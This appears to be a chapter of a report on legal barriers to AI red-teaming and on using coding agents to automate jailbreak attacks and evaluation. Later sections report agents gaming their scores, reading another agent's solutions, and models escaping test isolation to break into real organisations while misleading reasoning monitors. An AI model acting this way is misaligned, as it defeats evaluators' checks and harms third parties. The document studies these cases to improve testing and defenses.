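Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven developers in early 2024. They found that the terms for popular systems, including those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney, prohibited much of the research, such as jailbreaking, that had exposed faults in those systems. Enforcement was often lax, particularly at OpenAI, but the researchers knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. They found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven companies.

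*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* withholds most details of the account suspensions it reports to protect the people involved, so outsiders can't check whether the suspensions were unreasonable. It does describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper. He showed that the image generator Midjourney would reproduce copyrighted pictures, and Midjourney repeatedly suspended his accounts without warning or explanation. He lost hundreds of dollars in subscription fees, and the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses. Midjourney then added a warning to its terms that people who try to infringe copyright with its service may face legal action.

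The threat of a ban also affects what researchers choose to study. Many worked on Meta's Llama 2 because they could run it on their own machines, where nobody could suspend them. Longpre and colleagues say that researchers may also prefer mild attacks to dangerous ones, and text to images. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, and they acknowledge that it leaves out everyone who gave up before starting. It may therefore understate the problem, or overstate it if people with a grievance were readier to talk.

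The evidence on whether the risk of account bans limits jailbreaking research is mixed. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), which assesses requests for exemptions from a copyright law, cites several jailbreaking studies of commercial chatbots that met no apparent trouble. Southen finished his project by opening two more accounts. But one team that compared chatbots left Baidu's Ernie out of its main experiment, partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated failed jailbreaks. The team ran only a small test on Ernie, so the risk of a ban clearly limited what it learned.

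### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), applies to people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. It allows both prosecutions and private lawsuits. The academic has a valid account, so the legal question is whether using it in a way the terms forbid exceeds her authorised access.

A US Supreme Court decision offers testers limited help. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had looked up a licence plate in a police database in return for money. The Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his reason was improper. It left open whether a contract or policy can limit authorised access, or whether only technical barriers can. Longpre and colleagues call the legal analysis complex for attacks on AI models.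 They point out that when the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, the company tried to have the suit dismissed by arguing that the newspaper's research into ChatGPT amounted to hacking.

In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not bring charges under the CFAA over good-faith security research. Under its definition, the research must satisfy three conditions:

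- the person accesses the computer solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability";
- the person works in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals and the public;
- the person uses the resulting information mainly to promote security or safety.

The user who keeps his courier messages would fail at least the last of these. The academic could meet the second and third, but the first is doubtful, because "security flaw" may not cover a chatbot writing a scam message when nobody has broken into anything. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law raises the same doubt about research into discrimination, toxic language and synthetic intimate images. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for others, told CyberScoop that the Department's wording "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne has asked the Department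 for clearer guidance, and the Department has said it is exploring protection for people who report AI flaws.

The policy only guides federal prosecutors. Even if it clearly covers someone, a company can still sue them under the CFAA or close their account, and a later administration could change the policy without Congress's approval.

### Section 1201 and jailbreak prompts

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumventing technology that controls access to a copyrighted work. The programs around a chatbot are probably copyrighted at least in part, so some researchers feared that a jailbreak might violate this law. The Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions every three years, and in 2024 it considered one for research into biased and otherwise harmful output from AI systems. HackerOne and a group of academics supported the request. The bodies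 that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs opposed it, as did an association of app developers.

The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, recommended refusing the exemption, reasoning that the researchers didn't need one. Section 1201 covers a barrier only if people normally have to supply something, such as a password, to access the work. The Register applied this test to the three barriers the researchers had described.

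| Barrier | What the researcher does | Why section 1201 probably doesn't apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Account and password | Opens a new account after a ban | The new login is valid. Breaking into the login system would be a different matter. |
| Rate limit (a cap on how many requests a user can send in a given time) | Waits longer between requests | A rate limit asks users to hold back, not to supply anything, and waiting is closer to obeying it than evading it. |
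| Refusal training and filters | Writes a jailbreak prompt | A nearly endless variety of prompts gets through without any key, and the system seems to process a jailbreak like any other prompt. |

The Register also thought that any copying would probably count as fair use. She concluded that the real restrictions on the research are the terms of service and the companies' control of their own platforms, and that an exemption from section 1201 would change neither. She worried that granting one could do harm by implying that everyone it didn't cover was breaking the law. Levy's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research* reports that the Library of Congress, which makes the final decision, accepted her recommendation.

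The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advised on the request, agreed with the Register about new accounts and rate limits but not entirely about jailbreaks. Developers often train a model not to reveal its system prompt, and the NTIA argued that a researcher who uses a jailbreak to read the prompt circumvents an access control. The NTIA also believed researchers who said that fear of section 1201 was holding them back, but the Register wanted an example of a study dropped for this reason, and the record contained none.

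The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which had worked for the exemption through its Hacking Policy Council, took the refusal as partly good news. It says researchers threatened under section 1201 can now cite the Register's reasoning in their defence, but warns that this isn't an exemption and that people who break encryption for purposes other than security research may still be liable. A court could also disagree with the Register.

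The Register's reasoning doesn't make the academic's study authorised. In a footnote about researchers who open new accounts or break a platform's terms, she wrote that her finding "is not an approval of this conduct". She would have had serious reservations about an exemption for tests on servers that researchers have no legal right to use. Heavy use of a large model costs its owner money, and she mentioned the effect this might have on free and cheap services, as well as the risk of abuse.

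### The proposal for a safe harbour

The obstacle is mostly contractual, so companies could remove much of it by changing their contracts. In March 2024, Longpre and 22 other researchers from universities and non-profit organisations asked AI developers to make two promises.

Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its rules for reporting faults. It would treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, bring no claim under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and waive any terms of service that forbid the research. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

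The second promise, called a technical safe harbour, covers access to accounts, which researchers can still lose overnight even if they are safe from lawsuits. The company would try not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research. It would also explain any suspension, hear appeals, and restore accounts it had suspended by mistake, and it would promise not to restrict research because the findings might embarrass it.

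Both promises would cover any output that the usage policy forbids, including hate, fraud and abusive images. Several companies already had safe harbours in 2024, but these mostly covered traditional security faults, such as those that let attackers break into other people's accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider it essential to drop that condition, because a company is not a neutral judge of a researcher who has just criticised it.

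In return, researchers would have to attack only the systems in scope, report what they found, keep it confidential for the agreed period, and avoid disrupting the service or looking at other people's data. These conditions include most of the marks of an authorised test. Anyone who met them would have permission automatically, including the academic whose letter got no answer.

### Would it shield abusers?

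The proposed safe harbour would protect people based on what they did, which a company or court would check afterwards, so fraudsters would not qualify simply by calling themselves researchers. Anyone seeking protection would need to show that they had reported the fault promptly and harmed nobody. The safe harbour would not cover anything already illegal, and companies would still have to prevent misuse.

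This answer is convincing for lawsuits. The user with his collection of courier messages couldn't produce a report to the company, so the promise not to sue would give him nothing he lacks today. A criminal who planned to disappear wouldn't care about the promise either.

The case for accepting a claim of research and reviewing it later is weaker when a company is deciding whether to keep an account open, because the owner could send a scam message before the review. Suppose a company flags 1,000 accounts in a month for requests about fraud, and 10 of them belong to researchers. If a claim of research were enough to keep an account open, perhaps a tenth of the other 990 owners would make one. Only 10 of the resulting 109 claims, or about 9%, would be true.

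Longpre and colleagues recognise that telling researchers from abusers is the hard part, and they suggest two ways to do it. In the first, universities, non-profit organisations or a public body would approve researchers beforehand, under an arrangement like the one the University of Michigan used to help outside researchers study Meta's social media data. Each organisation would get its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse traced to those keys. In the example, a company that kept accounts open only for approved people would no longer have to guess which 10 of the 109 claims were true.

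Alternatively, a company can suspend the account first and offer a fair appeal afterwards, ideally with an outside reviewer. This leaves no gap for a fraudster to exploit, but an honest researcher may lose weeks of work while waiting for a decision.

Requiring approval beforehand also has drawbacks. An organisation that is held responsible for misuse may turn down the riskiest studies, which are sometimes the most valuable. The paper warns that companies might accept only a few partners and leave out their critics. Independent researchers such as Southen, who had no university backing, would have to find somebody to vouch for them.

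Neither promise protects anyone from the criminal law. A company can decide not to sue over an illegal image, but it can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. The paper therefore calls for governments to issue clear guidance and, where appropriate, create their own safe harbours.

### Reporting a flaw

A safe harbour that requires researchers to report faults works only if somebody receives the reports and acts on them. Software companies have had decades to develop a routine for this. But Longpre and colleagues write that AI researchers disagree about whether to warn a company before publishing and whether to release their prompts, and that their chance of getting a reply varies greatly between companies.

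A flaw in a model is also harder to report than a fault in ordinary software, which an engineer can usually reproduce by following the same steps. If the academic sends the company one scam message in Polish, the engineers may try her prompt three times and get a refusal each time. In a useful report, she would state that the chatbot complied in 34 of 100 attempts in Polish and 6 of 100 in English. She would also include the details that any success rate needs, a few shortened replies and her planned publication date.

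It may be unclear whether the company will treat such a report as valid. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic promises to evaluate reports promptly and to confirm and fix vulnerabilities, but it decides "at our sole discretion" whether a vulnerability exists. That rule is sensible when somebody claims to have found an open database, but it gives less assurance to a researcher whose finding is a difference between two percentages. Anthropic also asks researchers not to tell others about a vulnerability without notifying the company, though it says that it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing.

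*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a later paper led by Longpre, proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes that accept more than security faults and protect the people who report through them, and a shared system for passing a report to everyone it affects. The shared system matters because the same jailbreak may work on several companies' models. A researcher who tells only one developer leaves the others exposed, while telling each one separately takes more work and makes a leak more likely.

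### What companies have done so far

After reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues found it unclear what those phrases covered. Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, permitted stress testing and adversarial attacks if researchers reported their findings properly, but it made no explicit legal promise, according to Longpre and colleagues' summary for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

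More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal. In a follow-up memo, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre complained that Congress encouraged companies to protect security research but not yet AI safety research. The leading companies had promised at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a Stanford HAI brief by several of the same authors, says the companies kept this promise unevenly. The brief's own review of seven companies found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection as of February 2025, though policies may have changed since.

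On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched a standard text called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, to take no legal action over it, and to support the researcher if a third party takes legal action. SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) reports that the company also grants limited exemptions from its terms of service. The text covers attempts to get past a model's safeguards, which HackerOne's earlier safe harbour for security research did not clearly cover.

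HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide for its customers, shows that the framework meets one of the main demands from 2024. A company may not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, or withdraw the protection afterwards because of a disagreement. If the two sides can't agree, they are supposed to look to best practices and standards. But the guide doesn't name anyone to resolve the dispute, and AI research has fewer established practices than computer security. HackerOne, which makes its money from testing programmes, recommends the new text to all its customers, but they have to switch it on themselves, whereas the older text applies to new programmes by default.

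The framework covers only systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls, and adopting it doesn't widen a programme's scope. The homeware shop could adopt the framework and welcome attacks on its chatbot, but it couldn't promise anything on behalf of the supplier whose model writes the replies. A researcher who relied on the shop's badge could still lose an account with the supplier or get the shop's account suspended.

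No major AI laboratory appears to have announced adopting the framework. OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer CyberScoop's questions in January, and both have kept closer control of their own programmes. OpenAI selects outside testers through an application process, commissions each piece of work, and may ask some testers for as little as five to ten hours a year. These testers are as clearly authorised as the bounty participant, but the academic's supporters object to OpenAI choosing both the testers and their tasks.

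The Copyright Office is working on the exemptions that will apply from October 2027 to October 2030. *Policy Pulse* (2026) notes that the existing exemption for good-faith security research is due for renewal. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which needs a fuller review. The Office has sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes, and supporters have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence. If AI researchers want a different answer from the one they got in 2024, they will need to name studies that section 1201 has stopped. Even a successful request would not change the terms of service, so the academic could still lose her account.

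## Using AI coding assistants to write and run attacks

The homeware shop's larger test has 7,200 conversations, many of them ten turns long, which is too many to type by hand. An AI coding assistant, a language model that writes and runs code for its user over many steps, can write the program that sends them and have results ready the next morning. Some researchers also let the assistant invent the attacks.

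### Dividing the work

The person chooses the target, writes the scope and supplies the harm policy. The assistant builds the test harness, the program that sends each case to the target, saves the reply, passes it to a judge and counts the results. The assistant may also propose new cases, run them and sort the replies. The person then checks the replies and is responsible for the report.

Nearly all of this code is ordinary software. The harness uses the same code to send a question about a late lamp as to send a request for a scam message. New attacks come only from the step that writes the prompts or changes how the program writes them. The shop could keep that step separate by having the assistant build and debug the harness with harmless placeholder prompts. A tester would then load the real cases from a file the assistant never opens. This would save most of the labour without asking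 the assistant to write any attacks.

### An agent that assembles known attacks

Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe an agent, made by their company Dreadnode, that mostly automates assembling attacks from existing parts. A tester types an objective in plain English. The agent picks from a catalogue of more than 45 existing attacks and 450 ways of altering a prompt, writes a script that combines them, runs it, and grades the results by severity.

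The company tested the agent on Meta's Llama Scout with 68 harmful goals. The agent ran 674 attacks in about three hours, and the company reports a success rate of about 85%.

The 85% is a vendor's figure for its own product, and the detailed results don't support it on the usual definition. They list 401 full jailbreaks, 20 partial ones and 253 refusals, so 59.5% of the 674 attacks fully succeeded. The 85% matches the count of "findings", which is 573. That is 152 more than the full and partial jailbreaks combined, and the platform graded exactly 152 findings as low severity, so the 85% appears to include 152 refusals. Each "attack" was also a series of tries, averaging more than 11 (7,727 in total). Even 59.5% would be a poor result for Llama Scout, if the judge was right.

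Dheekonda and colleagues claim in their paper's subtitle to cut the work "from weeks to hours", but they acknowledge that they haven't formally compared the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's. They cite an earlier study, which two of them co-wrote, of 214,271 attempts on a set of AI security challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Participants who automate their attacks may also be more skilled, so automation may not explain the whole gap.

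### An agent that rewrites the attack program

A system from Microsoft called AutoRISE hands over more of the creative work. Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AUTORISE*, let a coding agent edit one file, a program that generates attack prompts. The agent isn't allowed to change the harness, which contains the target models, the judges and the scoring formula. In each cycle the agent reads the last results, writes down a guess about why the attacks worked or failed, and edits the file. The harness then runs the new version for five minutes. If the score rises, the agent keeps the edit, and otherwise it goes back to the previous version. The score is

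S = 0.6s + 0.1d + 0.1n + 0.1c + 0.1t

where s is the attack success rate, d measures how different the prompts are from one another, n is the share of prompts unlike those of the last three cycles, c is the share of harm categories with at least three successes, and t is the share of targets with at least one.

The researchers produced a fixed set of 200 prompts from each run. The agent developed the standard set over 36 cycles against four moderately protected models. On five other models, this set succeeded 40.0% of the time on average, 17.0 percentage points above the strongest of eight earlier prompt sets. The agent developed the second set over 150 cycles against two better-protected models, GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. That set succeeded 12.2% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 26.8% on o4-mini, compared with 1.4% and 11.0% for the best earlier sets, though it was tested on the same models used to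 develop it. The two runs cost $116 in API fees and took about 15 hours in total.

| Model not used for practice | AutoRISE standard set | Strongest earlier set overall | Best earlier set for that model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 88.0% | 37.0% | 37.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 65.0% | 41.6% | 41.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 23.0% | 24.6% | 24.6% |
| Grok 4 | 21.0% | 10.6% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
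| Average | 40.0% | 23.0% | 26.6% |

The 17-point gain depends heavily on GPT-4.1-mini, which is closely related to GPT-4.1, one of the practice models. Without GPT-4.1-mini, the averages are 28.0% and 19.5%, and the gain falls to 8.5 points. On Kimi-K2.5 and Grok 4, at least one earlier set did better than AutoRISE.

In a separate experiment, Gautam and colleagues tested how much the agent gained from writing new code by running it for 30 cycles against GPT-4.1 with three levels of freedom. In the last 13 cycles, attacks succeeded 46% of the time when the agent could change only numerical settings, 64% when it could also add new text templates, and 79% when it could rewrite the whole program. These are practice results on a single model, but they suggest that the most helpful freedom is also the hardest to review, because a tester has to read the whole program to see what changed.

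### How a rising score can mislead

An agent that searches for a high score will find prompts that fool the judge as well as prompts that get past the target's safeguards. Suppose an agent tries 1,000 prompts, of which 20 work. A judge that catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 2% of the failures will report about 38 successes, about 20 of them false. If the agent then writes more prompts like those 38, the share of false successes may grow, because fooling the judge may be easier than jailbreaking the target.

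AutoRISE reduces this risk by using three judge models from different companies and counting a success only when at least two agree. The researchers first gave the judges StrongREJECT's scoring instructions, but only 66.5% of the resulting flags were right, on average, across three human-labelled datasets. With new instructions, the figure rose to 91.3%.

But those 1,100 labelled replies came from existing datasets, not from AutoRISE's attacks. The same three judges also guided the search, selected the 200 prompts and scored the final test, so a judging error that the agent had learned to exploit would inflate the results at every stage. All three judges were also targets, two as practice models for the standard set and the third as GPT-5.2. In Dreadnode's case study, the same model wrote and judged the attacks.

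Agents sometimes stop improving the attack and start gaming the test. In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents wrote algorithms that search for attacks on models whose weights they could read. From about the 95th version in one run, Claude Code used tricks such as exceeding a fixed length limit and trying random starting points until one happened to score well. Its practice results improved dramatically, but the gain didn't carry over to held-out targets.

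OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, found an unintended shortcut within eight attempts. This shortcut was harder to catch because it had the best results of any method, both in practice and on held-out targets of the same kind. But on a more realistic task, it did worse than older methods with well-tuned settings.

An agent can also produce hundreds of successes from very few ideas. In one *Claudini* run, 46 of the 124 versions only retuned the settings of a single method. AutoRISE's formula gives 40% of the weight to variety and coverage, yet three techniques accounted for 90% of the successes in the standard run and two for 97% in the other. The weights help explain this, because a higher success rate can outweigh a loss of variety. For example, if two versions of the program have equal coverage, one that succeeds 50% of the time, with d = 0.6 and n = 0.8, scores 0.30 + 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.44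 before coverage is added. One that succeeds 80% of the time, with d = 0.2 and n = 0.3, scores 0.48 + 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.53, so the agent keeps it even though it is less varied.

A person reading all 573 of Dreadnode's findings during the three-hour run would have had about 19 seconds for each. Dheekonda and colleagues warn that automated judges can hallucinate or overstate severity, and the platform lets testers reclassify a finding and then recalculates the totals. This helps only if someone takes the time to review the findings. Anyone who opened a few dozen of the low-severity ones would probably have noticed the refusals.

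### Checking the agent's work

The shop can guard against most of these errors by withholding part of the evaluation from the agent. A second judge, which the agent never sees, should score the final attacks. The testers should also hold out whole behaviours, as in the shop's earlier plan, and include at least one test of a different kind, because held-out targets of the same kind did not expose Codex's shortcut.

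Suppose the agent reports that its fraud attacks succeed 15% of the time. With the second judge, the rate is 9% on the same replies and 4% on the held-out behaviours. The drop from 15% to 9% suggests that the agent has fitted its attacks to the first judge, or at least that the judges apply different standards. The drop from 9% to 4% suggests that it has fitted them to the practice behaviours. The shop should report the 4% after a fraud specialist has read a sample of the replies, mostly from the last cycles, when the agent has had longest to learn the first judge's mistakes.

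The harness should save every version of the program, every prompt and reply, and every verdict, including those from versions the agent discarded, because rerunning a prompt later may not reproduce the result. When Gautam and colleagues replayed AutoRISE's prompts, only about 29% worked again on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini, although the average success rates hardly changed between runs. Without the saved reply, nobody can tell whether an attack that fails today succeeded last week or only fooled the judge. Reviewers can also use the logs to count how many versions the agent tried, which matters because the best of 150 versions will look good partly by luck.

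The agent must not be able to edit the logs, the judges or the scoring. When Gautam and colleagues let their agent change only numerical settings, a program compared the file with the previous version after every cycle to check that the agent had changed nothing else.

### How an assistant can decide whether to help

So far we have assumed that the person using the assistant is an honest tester. But when someone asks an assistant to write attacks on a chatbot and says the owner has agreed, the assistant usually can't check whether that's true.

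Anyone can claim to have permission, so the claim is weak evidence. If 90% of honest testers claim permission and 80% of abusers do too, the claim multiplies the odds that the user is honest by only 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1. Some models in the over-refusal tests seemed to treat the claim as a sign of guilt, which would be justified only if abusers made it more often than testers do.

The task gives better evidence.

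| | Typical of a test | Typical of misuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | A named research model on the user's machine, or a test copy of a product | Somebody else's live service |
| Code | A harness with a judge, benign controls and logs | Only the part that produces attacks |
| Goals | Many behaviours taken from a written policy | One goal, repeated until something works |
| Output | Success rates and short fragments | Complete harmful replies, or a prompt ready to paste |
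| After a success | Record it and move on | Make the result more convincing or harder to detect |

An abuser can imitate the features in the middle column, but some of them limit the damage even when the user is lying. For example, a harness that runs against a local model and saves only the first 50 words of each reply is of little use to a fraudster. An assistant should therefore give more weight to limits on the output than to what the user says about himself.

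The stakes matter as much as the odds. Let p be the probability that the user is an honest tester, B the benefit of helping one, and H the harm of helping an abuser. Helping does more good than harm on average if pB > (1 − p)H, or

p > H / (B + H)

For a harness aimed at a local research model, B might be 5 and H might be 1, so the assistant should help if p is above about 17%. For a ready-made attack on a live service, H might be 20 and B might be only 1, because an authorised tester could usually use a test copy instead. The assistant should then help only if p is above about 95%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an assistant with the same doubts about the same person can reasonably accept one request and refuse the other.

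A coding assistant also has options between full help and refusal. It can ask who owns the target, build the harness and leave the prompts to the user, or offer to run the test on a local model. On a long job, it needs to check the target before each run, because changing one line of a settings file can redirect the harness from a laptop to a live service.

### The cost of a wrong refusal

Provider policies such as Anthropic's usage policy permit security work that the system's owner has authorised, but the assistant still has to rely on the user's claim to have that authorisation.

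In a vetted-access scheme, the company's staff check users before giving them access. Under Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, selected technology companies and operators of critical infrastructure can use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software vulnerabilities, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Anthropic has also restricted a later model, Mythos 5, to approved organisations. In June the US government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5. When the controls ended, a limited group of approved US organisations regained access. Both models are for software security work, but users of a similar scheme for jailbreak testing could also lose access suddenly, for reasons unrelated to their conduct.

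An honest tester or an abuser who gets a refusal may test fewer cases by hand, switch to another assistant, or give up. In *Claudini*, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 wrote attack algorithms about as good as those from Claude Opus 4.6, so a refusal from Claude alone might delay an abuser by an afternoon. It could delay an honest tester longer if her employer has approved only one assistant.

This is a good argument for helping with harnesses, which any competent programmer could write anyway, but a weaker one for helping with new attacks. AutoRISE recorded 837 successes across its two runs, at about 14 cents each in API fees, and someone who persuaded an assistant to do the same against a live service could reuse the results. For biological weapons, the harm from even a very small share of abusers could outweigh the benefit to everyone else. An assistant should therefore help freely with harnesses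 and with local research targets in most classes of harm. It should reserve help with ready-to-use attacks on live services, and with anything involving the gravest harms, for users whom a person has vetted.

### Why the scope needs a physical boundary

An agent with a legitimate task can still attack the wrong target. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability internally, without the classifiers that normally block such activity, to measure the most the models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

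Anthropic then searched its records of 141,006 test runs and found 6 in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Each model was doing a practice exercise that involved breaking into a fictional company's network. Each model was told in its prompt that everything was simulated and that it had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside contractor. In the most serious case, a model obtained login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations by the time of the report, and neither had noticed the break-in.

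None of the prompts stated which systems were in scope. Stating the scope would have helped with some models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a follow-up that adds a fourth incident, replayed parts of the runs with altered evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack significantly less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Clearer signs that the environment was real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

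The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar experience with Mythos 5 in its own test that July. Kumari reports that the model tried to attack a real software project and, in the investigation afterwards, continued even when told that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. When Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 launched the attack 83% of the time, while three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time. A written scope can't be the only barrier if its effect varies this much between models.

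Reading the model's reasoning isn't a reliable safeguard either. In July, Anthropic said that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. In September, it withdrew that explanation because it had relied too much on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, but they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated misled them too.

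Anthropic thinks none of its incidents would have happened if the test machines had been isolated as intended. OpenAI's machines were supposed to be isolated, but its models got out anyway. Testers therefore need to design the isolation assuming the agent will try to break it, and monitor the network during the test.

All of these were hacking tests. An agent that writes jailbreak prompts has no instruction to break into computers, but it often has a network connection, passwords and a score to raise. During one *Claudini* run, Codex discovered that another agent was using the same processors, read that agent's solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers had to stop and rewind the run. AutoRISE's agent has standing instructions not to ask for permission, since "the human may be away". In such a setup, only limits built into the machine can be relied on. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026)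 automated attacks on commercial AI agents and ran them in sandboxes, partly because the methods could reveal attacks that others could reuse.

The agent has to reach the chatbot, so the shop can't cut it off from the network completely. The shop can instead put the agent on a separate machine and route all its connections through a gateway that the agent has no password for. The gateway allows traffic only to the judge and a test copy of the chatbot. The copy contains invented customers and can't send email, and its access key has a spending limit and expires on the last day of the test. Before the agent starts, a tester tries to open an outside website from that machine to confirm that the connection fails. If the agent tries to reach any other address during the run, the gateway blocks the connection, pauses the test and alerts the person in charge.
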